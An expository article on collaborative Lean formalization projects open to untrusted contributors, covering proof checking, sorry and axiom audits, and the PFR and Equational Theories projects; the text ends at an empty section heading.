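# Collaborative formalization projects that accept contributions from untrusted authors

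## What a proof checker checks, and how a proof can be shared among strangers

In a collaborative formalization project, people work together to write a mathematical proof as computer code, in a language precise enough for a program to check every step. Each volunteer writes a small piece of the proof and sends it to a shared repository, where a program called a proof checker accepts or rejects it. Since 2023, several projects have accepted work from anyone, including people the organisers have never met and, increasingly, AI systems. The best known are the formalization of the Polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture (a result about sets of numbers), the Equational Theories Project (some 22 million small questions in algebra) and a project at Imperial College London on Fermat's Last Theorem. All three use Lean, a programming language that is also a proof assistant (software for writing formal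 proofs and checking them by machine).

Mathematicians normally establish trust without a proof checker. Bolan, Breitner and colleagues (2025) describe the usual process in *The Equational Theories Project*. A group of generally fewer than ten people, nearly all academics, discusses a problem at a whiteboard. Each person works out a piece of the solution, and the group merges and cross-checks the write-ups over several rounds. Once they feel reasonably confident, they send the paper to a journal, where referees read it. The authors are jointly responsible for the whole paper. This process is under strain even at this scale. Commelin and Topaz (2023) observe in *Abstraction boundaries and spec driven development in pure mathematics* that hundred-page papers are now routine and that refereeing a complex result regularly takes several years.

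Mutual checking becomes impractical with fifty contributors. Five co-authors form ten pairs who might check each other's work, and fifty form 1,225. The Equational Theories Project had more than fifty people in many time zones, with different professional backgrounds and sometimes no common mathematical vocabulary. Most did not know each other well enough to accept a colleague's lemma (a small result on the way to a larger one) without checking it, and they produced far more material than any of them could read. A single wrong lemma can invalidate every proof that depends on it, so a project cannot tolerate a few bad contributions. Tao (2025) lists the demand for complete rigour among the reasons why large collaborations are rare in mathematics, along with high barriers to entry and workflows that do not scale.

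In January 2009 the mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed on his blog that anybody with anything to say about a research problem should join in solving it. Hartnett's *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* recounts that dozens of people wrote thousands of comments on the first problem, an improvement of a theorem about patterns in coloured grids, and had a proof within months. They published it under the pseudonym D.H.J. Polymath, and fifteen more Polymath projects followed over the next decade. But each extra participant was another source of mistakes, and the only safeguard was a moderator who read everything carefully. The moderator's reading time therefore limited how many people could usefully take part.

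### From a statement to a checked proof

The product of three consecutive whole numbers is always a multiple of 6 (for instance, 4 × 5 × 6 = 120). To prove this in Lean, a contributor first states it formally.

```lean
theorem six_divides (n : ℕ) : 6 ∣ n * (n + 1) * (n + 2)
```

Here `n : ℕ` introduces an arbitrary natural number n, the vertical bar means "divides", and everything after the second colon is the claim.

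At its lowest level, a Lean proof is a tree of deductions in which every step applies a rule of inference, an axiom or an earlier theorem. These trees are long and unwieldy for all but the simplest claims, as Tan (2026) notes in *A Lean formalisation of the disproof of Ramaekers's conjecture*, so people write tactics instead. A tactic is a short command that corresponds to a move in an ordinary proof. For example, `induction` starts a proof by induction, and `ring` proves an equation by algebraic rearrangement. Some of the stronger tactics search for an argument by themselves. When Lean runs the tactics, they build the tree.

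A small core program called the kernel, which is the actual proof checker, then tests the tree step by step. According to the Lean reference manual, the kernel does nothing else. A bug in a tactic does not endanger the result, because the kernel rejects any faulty tree the tactic produces. The kernel applies the same test whether a proof comes from a professor, an anonymous student, a search program or a language model. The kernel can itself contain errors, and the Lean (2026) release notes for July record the repair of one that a malicious program could have exploited. But it is small, and *Verified Collaboration* (de Moura, 2025) points out that anyone who doubts it can export a proof and run it through an independently written checker.

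Lean has three standard axioms, which are principles it accepts without proof. One of them is a form of the axiom of choice. Users can add their own axioms, including false ones. *Axioms*, a chapter of the Lean manual, demonstrates this with an axiom that asserts a contradiction, then uses it to give a valid one-line proof that 2 = 5. For this reason, Lean tracks the axioms behind every theorem, and the command `#print axioms` lists them, including those used indirectly through other theorems.

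The word `sorry` stands in for a proof that nobody has written yet. It invokes a special axiom, `sorryAx`, which proves any statement. Lean prints a warning wherever `sorry` appears but continues checking, so other people can build on the statement before anyone proves it.

Few proofs derive everything they use from the axioms. Nearly every public Lean project in mathematics draws on Mathlib, the main community library of definitions and proved theorems. By de Moura's count, more than 500 people had contributed some 1.8 million lines to it as of May 2025. The library has to include even facts that a mathematician would never bother to write down. When Terence Tao, who later started two of the three projects named above, wrote his first Lean proof in 2023, he had to search Mathlib for a lemma to establish that three numbers greater than 1 add up to at least 3.

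These checks establish whether the proof proves the statement, but not whether the statement expresses what its author meant. The Lean manual's advice on validating proofs is to keep these two questions separate. If the organiser of the small project above had typed 3 instead of 6, the claim would have been weaker but still true, so somebody would have proved it and the kernel would have accepted the proof. Bolan and colleagues write that a verified proof of a flawed formal statement is mathematically meaningless, and that only human review can catch the flaw.

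Definitions can introduce less obvious errors. In Lean, x / 0 equals 0, and so does the logarithm of 0. Tan uses these conventions deliberately to avoid some side conditions. But a careless author may write a formula that a textbook would leave undefined for certain inputs. Lean will assign it a value there, which can make the theorem true or false for reasons unrelated to the intended mathematics. Anyone reading a formal statement therefore also has to read every definition it depends on.

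### Two strangers and one theorem

A number divisible by both 2 and 3 is divisible by 6, so the organiser can reduce the multiple-of-6 theorem to two lemmas and leave both open.

```lean
lemma two_divides (n : ℕ) : 2 ∣ n * (n + 1) * (n + 2) := by
  sorry

lemma three_divides (n : ℕ) : 3 ∣ n * (n + 1) * (n + 2) := by
  sorry

theorem six_divides (n : ℕ) : 6 ∣ n * (n + 1) * (n + 2) := by
  have h2 := two_divides n
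  have h3 := three_divides n
  omega
```

The last three lines bring in the two lemmas and leave the remaining arithmetic to `omega`, a tactic for whole numbers. Lean compiles this file but warns that each lemma uses `sorry`. The main theorem gets no warning, and the editor puts its usual check marks beside it, because the step from the lemmas to the theorem is correct. The theorem's dependence on `sorry` shows up only in the axiom listing, where the output of `#print axioms six_divides` includes `sorryAx`.

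Two strangers each take a lemma. The first argues that either n or n + 1 is even. The second considers the remainder when n is divided by 3. If it is 0, n is a multiple of 3; if it is 1, n + 2 is; if it is 2, n + 1 is. Whoever finishes first replaces one `sorry` with a proof, and one warning disappears, but `sorryAx` stays in the listing for the main theorem because the other lemma is still open. When the second proof arrives, `sorryAx` disappears from the listing and only standard axioms remain. The organiser's three lines stay the same throughout, and the strangers don't need to communicate with each other.

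They can work this way because Lean doesn't use the proof of a lemma when applying it. In *does lean use the proof of a lemma when applying it*, a post on the Lean community's chat forum, the beginner rzeta0 (2024) was surprised that code built on an unproved lemma compiled without error. Kyle Miller replied that only the statement matters. Commelin and Topaz write that after checking a proof, Lean retains only a single bit of information about it, that it is valid. The second stranger could have used a page of clumsy case distinctions or the output of a search program, or could replace the proof with a better one next year, without affecting anything that depends on the lemma.

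The two strangers do have to share the wording of the lemmas, and somebody has to get that wording right. If the organiser had asked for a proof that 4 divides the product, the main theorem would still have compiled on top of the two placeholders, with a small change to its last lines. But 1 × 2 × 3 is 6, which is not a multiple of 4, so the first stranger would have been working on a lemma that nobody can prove. Because contributors can work in any order, a lot of finished work can depend on a false lemma before someone tries to prove it and discovers the problem.

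A serious project may have hundreds of lemmas where this one has two, and it needs a way to keep track of them. A blueprint is a plan of the proof in ordinary mathematical language. It breaks the argument into small definitions and lemmas and links each one to its Lean version. Software uses the blueprint to draw a dependency graph, a diagram that shows which results each lemma needs and uses colour to mark which results contributors have finished. Projects also use two tools from software engineering, pull requests and continuous integration. A contributor submits a proof by opening a pull request, a proposed change to the shared repository that a maintainer (someone with authority over the repository) can accept or refuse. Continuous integration is a set of scripts that automatically rebuild the project and run the proof checker on each pull request.

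### The Liquid Tensor Experiment and the Busy Beaver Challenge

The blueprint and the dependency graph had already been used to formalize one very hard proof. Peter Scholze and Dustin Clausen had proved a theorem about liquid vector spaces, the technical core of a programme to make real and complex analysis accessible to algebraic methods. Scholze still had doubts about it and suspected that nobody else had gone through the details. As Quanta Magazine (2021) reported, he publicly challenged the formalization community on 5 December 2020 to check it. Within about half a year, a team led by Johan Commelin had confirmed the lemma that worried Scholze most, with minor corrections. The Lean community's *Completion of the Liquid Tensor Experiment* (2022) dates the completion of the full proof to 14 July 2022.

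De Moura reports that Commelin said he could see only two steps ahead while leading the work, and that the team finished without fully understanding the entire proof. Slides on the project at the Topos Institute (2022) describe this as an advantage: contributors can choose the subprojects that suit them without seeing the big picture, because the proof checker guarantees that the parts fit together. The checker could not guarantee that the theorem's statement in Lean matched what Scholze meant. The definitions were new and intricate, and readers could not easily check them either, so the Lean community published a folder of worked examples to help non-experts judge the definitions for themselves. The project is good evidence that people can divide up a proof that none of them fully understands. It is weaker evidence about large groups of unknown contributors, because it involved about a dozen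 mathematicians and several computer scientists.

The Busy Beaver Challenge is the better precedent for crowds. A Turing machine is a minimal model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. The fifth Busy Beaver number, BB(5), is the most steps that such a machine with five internal states and two symbols can take on a blank tape before it halts. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps. Showing that no other machine runs longer before halting requires deciding whether each of 181,385,789 machines ever halts. Tristan Stérin set up a website for the task in 2022, and hundreds of people joined the discussions. Most contributors had no academic affiliation, and some stayed anonymous.

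The Busy Beaver group at first relied on rules that people had to enforce. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes two: an independent contributor had to reproduce every algorithm with matching results, and each algorithm needed a written proof that it was correct. In the spring of 2024, a contributor known only as mxdys released a proof of the whole result in Coq, a proof assistant since renamed Rocq. The proof drew on two years of the group's work, added many new ideas, and made both rules unnecessary. The group had thought that a proof assistant could not feasibly run through all the machines.

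The argument for a single awkward machine takes almost 7,000 lines of Coq, but people only have to read the main theorem and the definitions behind it, which fill one file of 121 lines. Blanchard and colleagues say a reader can follow this file without any knowledge of Coq. The finished proof relies on one axiom, a widely accepted principle about when two functions are equal. Because the proof came from a pseudonymous source, Coq experts also went over it to rule out the possibility that it exploited a bug in Coq itself.

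## The Polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa formalization, 2023

On 9 November 2023, Timothy Gowers, Ben Green, Freddie Manners and Terence Tao shared a 28-page proof of the Polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture (PFR), first proposed by Katalin Marton. In Quanta Magazine's *A Team of Math Proves a Critical Link Between Addition and Sets* (2023), a mathematician outside the team described the proof as "more or less completely out of the blue". On 13 November, Tao asked on the Lean community's chat forum for volunteers to help him formalize it. He was already confident that the paper was correct, but he explained in *Welcome!* (2023) that he wanted to better understand formalization, especially how people could collaborate on it. The group finished formalizing the proof on 5 December, 22 days after his message.

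### Sets with few sums

The theorem concerns F₂ⁿ, the set of all strings of n zeros and ones. Strings add position by position, with 1 + 1 = 0, so 1100 + 0110 = 1010. For a set A of strings, the sumset A + A contains every sum of two members of A, including each member added to itself. A subspace is a non-empty set that contains all its own sums, so its sumset is no larger than the set itself. A coset of a subspace is the subspace shifted by a fixed string.

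Gowers, Green and colleagues, in *On a conjecture of Marton*, proved that a set with a small sumset must lie close to a subspace. Take a non-empty set A in F₂ⁿ and a number K with

|A + A| ≤ K|A|.

Then there is a subspace H, no larger than A, such that at most 2K¹² cosets of H cover the whole of A.

For example, let A consist of the five strings 0000, 1000, 0100, 1100 and 0010. Its sumset has eight members, so K can be 8/5. Five strings with less structure, such as 0000 and the four strings with a single 1, have eleven sums. The first four members of A form a subspace H, and shifting H by 0010 gives a coset that contains the fifth, so two cosets cover A. The theorem's limit is 2 × 1.6¹², or about 563 cosets, which is too large to be useful for five strings. But the limit depends only on K, so it is the same for a set of a billion strings with the same K. An older theorem, which Tao (2024)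 cites in *Marton's Polynomial Freiman-Ruzsa conjecture*, gives a limit of K² × 2^(K⁴ + 1). For K = 10, the older limit has more than 3,000 digits, while 2K¹² is two trillion.

The proof uses entropy instead of counting. The entropy of a random variable measures how uncertain its value is. For a string picked uniformly at random from A, the entropy is the logarithm of the size of A, so a question about the sizes of A and A + A becomes a question about the entropy of random strings and their sums. Tao expected the appendix on the basic facts about entropy to be harder to formalize than the main argument.

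Floris van Doorn posted a Lean version of the theorem within an hour and a half of Tao's first message. In *statement of PFR conjecture* (van Doorn, 2023), he first thought he could drop the condition that A is non-empty, then noticed that the theorem would be false without it. Every subspace contains the all-zero string, so none can be as small as an empty set. The final statement used only one definition from outside Mathlib, and Tao later wrote a version without it. People could judge whether the Lean statement matched the mathematics more easily than they could for the Liquid Tensor Experiment.

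Tao's formal statement of an extension to infinite groups, drafted on 27 November, had a less obvious error. Patrick Massot noticed that the assumptions did not require A to be finite. Lean's function for counting a set's members returns 0 for an infinite set, so for infinite A the condition |A + A| ≤ K|A| became 0 ≤ 0. Massot wrote a corrected statement and proved it the next day.

### Task lists

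Yaël Dillies, who had recently built a blueprint for another project, set up the PFR blueprint. Tao announced the skeleton in *Blueprint is starting!* (2023) on 15 November, less than two days after his first message. He then rewrote each step of the paper as a blueprint entry, and he or another contributor stated the step in Lean with `sorry` in place of the proof. By 20 November, according to Tao's *Update thread!* (2023), the blueprint covered all the main steps more or less completely.

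Tao posted numbered lists of tasks for volunteers. The list of 22 November, in Tao's *New version of "outstanding tasks"* (2023), eventually had 22 entries. Each linked to the blueprint, and most included a remark about the expected difficulty or the earlier results to combine. Anyone could claim an entry by replying in the thread, first come, first served. Tao then added the person's name to the post, and edited it again once the finished proof arrived as a pull request.

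The task lists went out of date quickly, and Tao remarked in *Outstanding tasks, version 3.0* (2023) that he seemed to need a new one every 48 hours or so. People were completing tasks so fast that on 23 November he split one section of the proof into six small claims that might suit beginners. He wrote that he was racing to keep the blueprint, the list and the Lean placeholders up to date without doing any coding himself.

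Contributors claimed tasks informally and could easily give them up. Shreyas Srinivas, who came from theoretical computer science and expected to be the least experienced person there, claimed a task about uniform random variables for the evening and gave it up less than an hour and a half later. Sébastien Gouëzel finished it. Anyone who got stuck on part of a proof could leave that part as a separate lemma with its own `sorry`, and Tao would add it to the list.

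All this bookkeeping depended on people, who sometimes made mistakes. The blueprint wrongly marked the definition of conditional independence as complete, which held up two other tasks until Tao supplied a definition. Van Doorn later found a triangle inequality that the blueprint listed as proved although its Lean proof was still a `sorry`. The project turned out not to need the inequality. Kevin Buzzard, who was planning the Fermat project, recalled that two people had once worked on the same thing.

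### One lemma about entropy

Item 7 on the list of 22 November shows how a task could pass from one contributor to another. Near its end, the proof uses four independent random strings, X₁, X₂, X₁′ and X₂′, where each primed string has the same distribution as its unprimed partner. The task was to bound several values of mutual information, which measures how much one random variable reveals about another. Tao noted that the results needed for the bound were still far from proved, but that deriving the bound from them should be a routine combination of inequalities.

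Kyle Miller started on it three hours after Tao posted the list. A little over two hours later, he had completed the derivation except for one identity:

I[X₁ + X₂ : X₁′ + X₁ | S] = I[X₁′ + X₂ : X₁′ + X₁ | S], where S = X₁ + X₂ + X₁′ + X₂′.

Each side is the mutual information between the sums on either side of the colon, given the value of S. The proof on paper swaps X₁ and X₁′, which turns the left side into the right. The swap changes no probabilities because X₁ and X₁′ have the same distribution and all four strings are independent. Tao did not mention this step when he described the task as routine.

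Miller left the identity for somebody else to prove, and Tao relisted it as the first open item in his *Outstanding tasks, version 4.0* (2023), posted on 27 November. The entry pointed to an earlier lemma that copying a random variable preserves its entropy. Mantas Baksys claimed the task that afternoon, and the proof was in the repository by 29 November. Next to it was a comment under his name about a side condition that had made Lean time out. The condition was that a certain function is measurable, which a mathematician would hardly mention on paper.

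### Who took part

Tao thanked nineteen people by name when he announced the completed proof, and apologised for any omissions. Watkins (2025), in *Proof assistants (part 2)*, puts the group at about thirty, including computer scientists and people who simply enjoyed solving puzzles. There is no published breakdown of their backgrounds, but judging from the forum threads, many were already well known in the Lean community. Massot had written the original blueprint software, Bhavik Mehta had formalized a recent breakthrough in Ramsey theory, and Rémy Degenne was developing probability theory for Mathlib. Utensil Song, who had adapted the blueprint software to the current version of Lean, wrote that a significant portion of Mathlib's experts had joined in.

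There were fewer newcomers. Tao was one, having completed only one small formalization before. The clearest example of a stranger is a hobbyist known only as llllvvuu, who had found no other way to engage with mathematics since college. With Jonas Bayer and Paul Lezeau, llllvvuu proved a lemma that the main theorem needed. Tao's *Outstanding tasks, version 5.0* (2023) records that in the last days before completion, llllvvuu, working alone, also proved a lemma for an application of PFR in under eight hours.

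The project was open to strangers, but it did not have to handle many of them. In Tao's thread *Project completed! Thoughts and reflections?* (2023), Johan Commelin, who had led the Liquid Tensor Experiment, attributed much of the help to the project's high profile. Massot wrote more bluntly that Peter Scholze or Terence Tao could start a project and immediately have fifteen people working on it, but "it simply doesn't work otherwise". He pointed to another Lean project, on a special case of Fermat's Last Theorem, which had finished at almost the same time after much slower progress. Participants in the thread complained about duplicated effort, gaps in Mathlib and slow software, but none mentioned a bad contribution from someone they didn't know. PFR is therefore good evidence that a hobbyist's proof can go into a research-level formalization on the same terms as an expert's, but it provides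 almost no evidence about how such a project would handle many careless or dishonest contributions.

The Polymath projects were limited by the moderator's reading time. In the PFR project, the checker did the line-by-line reading, and the limit was how fast Tao could write up lemmas for volunteers to prove. By 27 November, volunteers had claimed every lemma. When Massot asked whether anything was left for him to prove, Tao suggested the extension to infinite groups, which had not been on the list.

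### What worked and what was slow

Tao estimated that he had written about 5% of the code. He spent most of his time organising the blueprint and coordinating people. He found this encouraging because it suggested that mathematicians could lead such projects without much skill in Lean. In a Mastodon post, he used the term "decoupling" to describe how contributors could prove a lemma without understanding the whole proof, mathematicians could write the blueprint without knowing how Lean works, and Lean experts could improve the definitions without knowing the field.

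Several participants credited the project's success largely to the blueprint's level of detail. Van Doorn said a Lean expert could quite easily formalize a single lemma from it without knowing where the lemma fitted into the proof. Massot argued that everybody loses time to technical problems in Lean, but the main obstacle is usually a vague understanding of the mathematics, and a detailed blueprint removes much of that vagueness.

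Degenne stressed the importance of continuous integration, because without it a contributor could break ten other files and not notice. Tao's administrator rights, for example, let him update the repository without the automatic checks, and he admitted to breaking the build many times.

The slowest steps were often the ones that mathematicians consider obvious. Tao found the interesting parts of the argument relatively straightforward to formalize, while basic properties of independent random variables delayed the group near the end. Degenne contributed more than 5,000 lines and thought that none of them concerned the main part of the paper; they covered the entropy material in the appendix. The group chose to define entropy on general probability spaces, although Tao said that finite ones would be enough for the theorem. Mehta had pointed out that the general version would be easier to move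 into Mathlib later, but it required proving extra conditions. Srinivas wondered afterwards how a version restricted to finite spaces would have compared.

Formalization revealed only very minor typos in the original paper. The blueprint had more mistakes, mainly missing technical conditions and wrong dependencies, all easy to fix. Massot warned against reading too much into the speed. He estimated that mathematicians had posted at least 2,000 papers online during those three weeks, while this large group had formalized one. Song added that one person had been able to break nearly the whole PFR proof into manageable pieces, which would be impossible for Fermat's Last Theorem.

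Nobody in this discussion reported using AI on the PFR proof, but several participants expected it to help with later projects. Siddhartha Gadgil wrote that the language model GPT-4 was already very good at turning Lean into English, and suggested using it to translate ordinary mathematics into blueprint form. Tao thought that translating English to blueprint and then blueprint to Lean was much more feasible than translating English directly to Lean.

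### Later phases

A second phase began in December 2023. In *PFR extensions* (2023), Tao set out tasks for lowering the exponent in 2K¹² from 12 to 11, using an argument that Jyun-Jie Liao had posted in a comment on Tao's blog. Bloom (2023) took over some of the blueprint writing and announced in *Weak PFR over the integers* that he had written the entries for a related theorem about whole numbers.

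The third phase, which opened in May 2024, aimed to lower the exponent to 9, following a new paper by Liao, and to extend the theorem to m-torsion groups, in which the sum of m copies of any element is zero. Tao (2024), in *New PFR bounds, outstanding tasks V1*, divided the argument for the extension alone into 46 definitions, lemmas and theorems.

Gouëzel reached exponent 9 in November 2024, after completing all fifteen tasks on the current list in just over two weeks. He could copy lemmas from the proof for exponent 11, adjust the statements and repair the proofs wherever Lean reported errors. But when he listed the axioms behind the finished theorem, `sorryAx` was among them. Tao's *Outstanding tasks for PFR III, version 3.0* (2024) records that Gouëzel traced it to a `sorry` that Dillies had left in a supporting lemma during a reorganisation, as an easy exercise for someone else. Since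 that change, every main theorem in the project had depended on an unproved lemma. Dillies was one of the group's most trusted contributors and had hidden nothing, but the gap was noticed only through an axiom audit.

Volunteers were scarce by the time of the m-torsion work. *Outstanding tasks for PFR III, version 4.0* (2025), Tao's final list, had seventeen tasks for it, and Tao completed at least fifteen himself before the work ended on 30 July 2025. One lemma with a three-line proof in the blueprint took him about an hour to formalize, in 25 lines of Lean. Others took four or five hours, and one took most of a day. He used GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that suggests code, partly to see whether it could transfer proofs between similar tasks. When he needed dozens of similar side conditions and had already proved one by hand, Copilot helped with the rest, though he still had to correct a line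 or two, and it did much worse without such an example.

Dillies began preparing material for Mathlib as soon as the first phase ended. The project page, *The Polynomial Freiman-Ruzsa Conjecture*, lists 22 files that are good candidates for the library because they depend on nothing else in the project. Progress on the central concepts has been slow. According to the repository's README, Mathlib still had no definition of Shannon entropy when the project registered its reference statements in 2026.

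## The Equational Theories Project, 2024–2025: how 22 million questions were settled

The PFR volunteers started from a finished proof. On 25 September 2024, Tao launched the Equational Theories Project to find out whether a similar crowd could answer open questions. The topic came from a MathOverflow question about algebraic identities. Tao had suggested it on social media in 2023, but nobody volunteered. He chose it a year later, when he was looking for a trial project, because it required little advanced mathematics and consisted of millions of loosely connected problems whose answers a program could check. In slides from September 2025, Bolan and colleagues describe it as a maximally favourable environment for collaborative research, so projects on other subjects may well go less smoothly.

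### Magmas, laws and implications

A magma is a set with an operation, written ◇, that combines any two members of the set into a member of the set. The whole numbers with addition form a magma, but the operation does not have to follow any of the usual rules of arithmetic. An equational law is an equation that holds for every choice of members, such as the commutative law x ◇ y = y ◇ x or the associative law x ◇ (y ◇ z) = (x ◇ y) ◇ z. One law implies another if every magma that satisfies the first also satisfies the second.

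Some implications take one line to prove. Suppose a magma satisfies x = x ◇ y for all members x and y. Replacing y with y ◇ x gives x = x ◇ (y ◇ x), so the first law implies the second.

Refuting an implication takes a counterexample, a magma that satisfies the first law but violates the second. The following magma has two members, 0 and 1, and its operation is the logical function NAND, which gives 0 only when both inputs are 1.

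| ◇ | 0 | 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 1 | 1 |
| **1** | 1 | 0 |

The table is symmetric, so the operation is commutative. But (0 ◇ 0) ◇ 1 = 1 ◇ 1 = 0, while 0 ◇ (0 ◇ 1) = 0 ◇ 1 = 1, so it is not associative. The commutative law therefore does not imply the associative law.

The project considered all laws that use the operation at most four times. Apart from differences in notation, there are 4,694 of them, each with a number, such as E43 for the commutative law and E4512 for the associative law. The task was to decide, for each of the 4,694 × 4,693 = 22,028,942 ordered pairs of different laws, whether the first law implies the second. The general problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can solve every case, so nobody could be sure in advance that known methods would be enough for these laws.

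The contributors completed the last formal proof on 14 April 2025. According to Bolan and colleagues, 8,178,279 implications are true and 13,855,357 are false, counting the 4,694 trivial cases in which a law implies itself. Many laws are equivalent to each other, so the collection reduces to 1,415 classes. The largest contains 1,496 laws, which only a one-member magma can satisfy. One of them is x = y ◇ z, which makes any two members equal because both must equal the same y ◇ z.

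### From 22 million questions to 600,000 proofs

A single magma can settle many questions. If it satisfies a of the 4,694 laws and violates the other b, then none of the a laws implies any of the b laws, so it refutes a × b implications. If it satisfied half of the laws, it could in principle refute as many as 2,347 × 2,347, or about 5.5 million. The contributors wrote a Lean command, `Facts`, to record which laws a magma satisfies and which it violates.

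Other answers follow by transitivity. If law A implies law B and B implies C, then A implies C. Transitivity also produces refutations. The commutative law implies E4531, x ◇ (y ◇ z) = (y ◇ z) ◇ x, which is commutativity applied to x and y ◇ z. If E4531 implied the associative law, the commutative law would imply it too, but the NAND table already shows that it doesn't. So E4531 does not imply the associative law, and nobody has to prove this separately.

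Duality roughly halves the remaining work. Every law has a mirror image, which reverses the order of each product, so the mirror image of x = x ◇ y is x = y ◇ x. Swapping the rows and columns of a magma's table gives a magma that satisfies the mirror images of the laws the original satisfies. Proving or refuting an implication therefore also settles its mirror image.

With these shortcuts, 10,657 proofs of implications and 586,925 refutations, covering 2.7% of the 22 million pairs, were enough to determine the rest. Compiling a separate Lean theorem for every pair would have taken too long, so programs outside Lean derive the other 97% from the formalized results.

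The report's abstract describes all the answers as validated by Lean, which is slightly too strong. The kernel checked the starting results, but the full list of answers also depends on those outside programs. Bolan and colleagues say that a single Lean theorem could in principle cover the whole graph of implications, but nobody had written one by December 2025. The kernel would not detect a mistake in following chains of implications, but the risk is probably small because this is a standard computation that anyone can repeat with different software.

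### Where the proofs came from

The true implications were easier to settle. Contributors first ran a program that applied one law to parts of another and looked for a match, as in the one-line proof above. This produced about 15,000 implications directly, and about four million more followed by transitivity. Together, these made up roughly half of all the true implications. People proved very few by hand.

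Automated theorem provers supplied the remaining proofs. These programs, which are much older than language models, search for proofs using fixed logical rules. Vampire and Prover9, the two that contributors used most for this purpose, usually look for a proof by contradiction. They assume that the first law holds and the second fails, then derive consequences until two of them conflict. With its default settings, Prover9 takes at most a second to prove everything that a given law implies among the 4,694, except for four laws that take somewhat longer. At that rate, proving all the true implications from the other 4,690 laws takes less than an hour and a half.

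These provers are complicated and can have bugs, so contributors wrote scripts that translated the steps of each successful search into a Lean proof for the kernel to check.

Brute-force search was the most productive way to refute the false implications. Contributors tested every possible table with two, three or four members, about 4.3 billion in all, which took 165 hours of processor time. They found 524 tables that together refute 13,632,566 implications, or 98.4% of the false ones. Bolan and colleagues give the share as 96.3%, but that percentage only fits the 13,345,053 refutations they attribute to tables with up to three members. Their subtotals also add up to slightly more than their total. Using the sum of the subtotals would raise the share to 99.3%, so small tables account for nearly all the refutations on either count.

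There are about 3 × 10¹⁷ tables with five members, far too many to test. Contributors therefore looked at larger magmas whose operation has a simple formula, especially linear models of the form x ◇ y = ax + by. These were useful for laws such as E1286, x = y ◇ (((x ◇ y) ◇ x) ◇ y). Apart from the trivial one-member magma, the smallest magma that satisfies this law has seven members, so the search of small tables could not rule out any implication from E1286.

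A linear model can. Take the numbers from 0 to 10, do all arithmetic modulo 11 (keep only the remainder after division by 11), and let x ◇ y = x + 7y. The right-hand side of E1286 can be worked out from the inside:

- x ◇ y = x + 7y
- (x ◇ y) ◇ x = 8x + 7y
- ((x ◇ y) ◇ x) ◇ y = 8x + 14y = 8x + 3y
- y ◇ (8x + 3y) = 56x + 22y = x

The last step works because 56 is one more than a multiple of 11 and 22 is a multiple of 11. The magma therefore satisfies E1286. But 1 ◇ 1 = 8, so the magma violates the law x = x ◇ x, and E1286 does not imply that law. A computer can search through values of a, b and the modulus much faster than through arbitrary tables.

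Bolan and colleagues report that the simple methods, including the provers and transitivity, together left about a thousand of the 22 million questions open. By 16 October 2024, three weeks after the launch, 362 remained. Settling those and formalizing the proofs took another six months. Apart from small tables, there is no published breakdown of how many refutations came from linear models or from the other methods. The methods overlap, so their shares would not add up to 100%.

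### The last thousand questions

Many of the remaining refutations required an infinite magma. The contributors' model case was a pair of laws that they nicknamed Asterix and Obelix:

- Asterix (E65): x = y ◇ (x ◇ (y ◇ x))
- Obelix (E1491): x = (y ◇ x) ◇ (y ◇ (y ◇ x))

In a finite magma, Asterix implies Obelix. Replacing x by y ◇ x in Asterix gives

y ◇ x = y ◇ ((y ◇ x) ◇ (y ◇ (y ◇ x))).

If the leading y ◇ can be cancelled from both sides, the result is Obelix. Asterix also shows that every x has the form y ◇ (something), so multiplying by y on the left reaches every member of the magma. On a finite set, a function that reaches every member cannot send two different members to the same one, so the cancellation is valid. On an infinite set, the cancellation can fail. For example, halving a natural number and rounding down reaches every natural number but sends both 2 and 3 to 1.

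To show that Asterix does not imply Obelix in general, contributors developed what they called a greedy construction, which fills in an infinite table one entry at a time. A shorter example of the method shows that E73, x = y ◇ (y ◇ (x ◇ y)), does not imply x ◇ (x ◇ x) = (x ◇ x) ◇ x. It starts with four entries:

0 ◇ 0 = 1, 0 ◇ 1 = 2, 0 ◇ 2 = 0, 1 ◇ 0 = 3.

These already violate the second law, because 0 ◇ (0 ◇ 0) = 2 and (0 ◇ 0) ◇ 0 = 3. The remaining entries have to be chosen so that the whole table satisfies E73.

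The construction fills a missing entry with a number that has not appeared before. For example, it sets 0 ◇ 3 = 4. Since 3 is 1 ◇ 0, E73 now requires 0 ◇ 4 = 1, so the construction adds that entry too. To prevent conflicts between such requirements, it never repeats a number within a column and never lets x ◇ y equal y. The main work is to prove that these two rules always allow the next entry. Repeating the step forever produces a complete table on the natural numbers that satisfies E73 and still contains the original violation.

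Once contributors understood the method, they could automate it, and it settled hundreds of other cases. But according to Bolan and colleagues, the case distinctions in these arguments contained many edge cases that were easy to miss, and the automated provers and Lean often revealed gaps that required changes, sometimes major ones, to the rules. In the PFR project, by contrast, formalization had found only minor typos in the original paper.

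A few questions required more specialised ideas. One was whether E1485, x = (y ◇ x) ◇ (x ◇ (z ◇ y)), implies E151, x = (x ◇ x) ◇ (x ◇ x). It does not, and the counterexample is a variation on the NAND table, which itself satisfies both laws. The elements are strings of five zeros and ones, arranged in a circle, and each position of x ◇ y is the NAND of the next position in x and the previous position in y. This operation satisfies E1485. However, 10000 ◇ 10000 = 11111 and 11111 ◇ 11111 = 00000, so E151 fails for x = 10000 because its right-hand side is 00000. None of the project's other methods seemed able to settle this question easily.

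Perhaps two dozen refutations needed a delicate construction of their own. The hardest was that E1729, x = (y ◇ y) ◇ ((y ◇ x) ◇ y), does not imply E817, x = x ◇ ((x ◇ x) ◇ (x ◇ x)). A finite counterexample is impossible. E1729 means that three steps bring every x back to itself: multiply by y on the left, then by y on the right, then by y ◇ y on the left. In a finite magma, all three steps are reversible, so they also cancel if one starts with the second step and ends with the first:

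y ◇ ((y ◇ y) ◇ (x ◇ y)) = x.

Setting x equal to y turns this into E817.

The contributors therefore had to build an infinite magma. For laws like this one, they first chose a smaller magma to serve as the set of squares, the members of the form x ◇ x. They then added new members, chose their squares, and filled in the products of squares with new members, followed by the products of two new members. They used variants of the greedy construction at several stages. Finding and formalizing the proof took several months, during which they repeatedly revised the blueprint and the Lean code. The final version has just over 4,000 lines of Lean, written by several people.

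### The finite question that is still open

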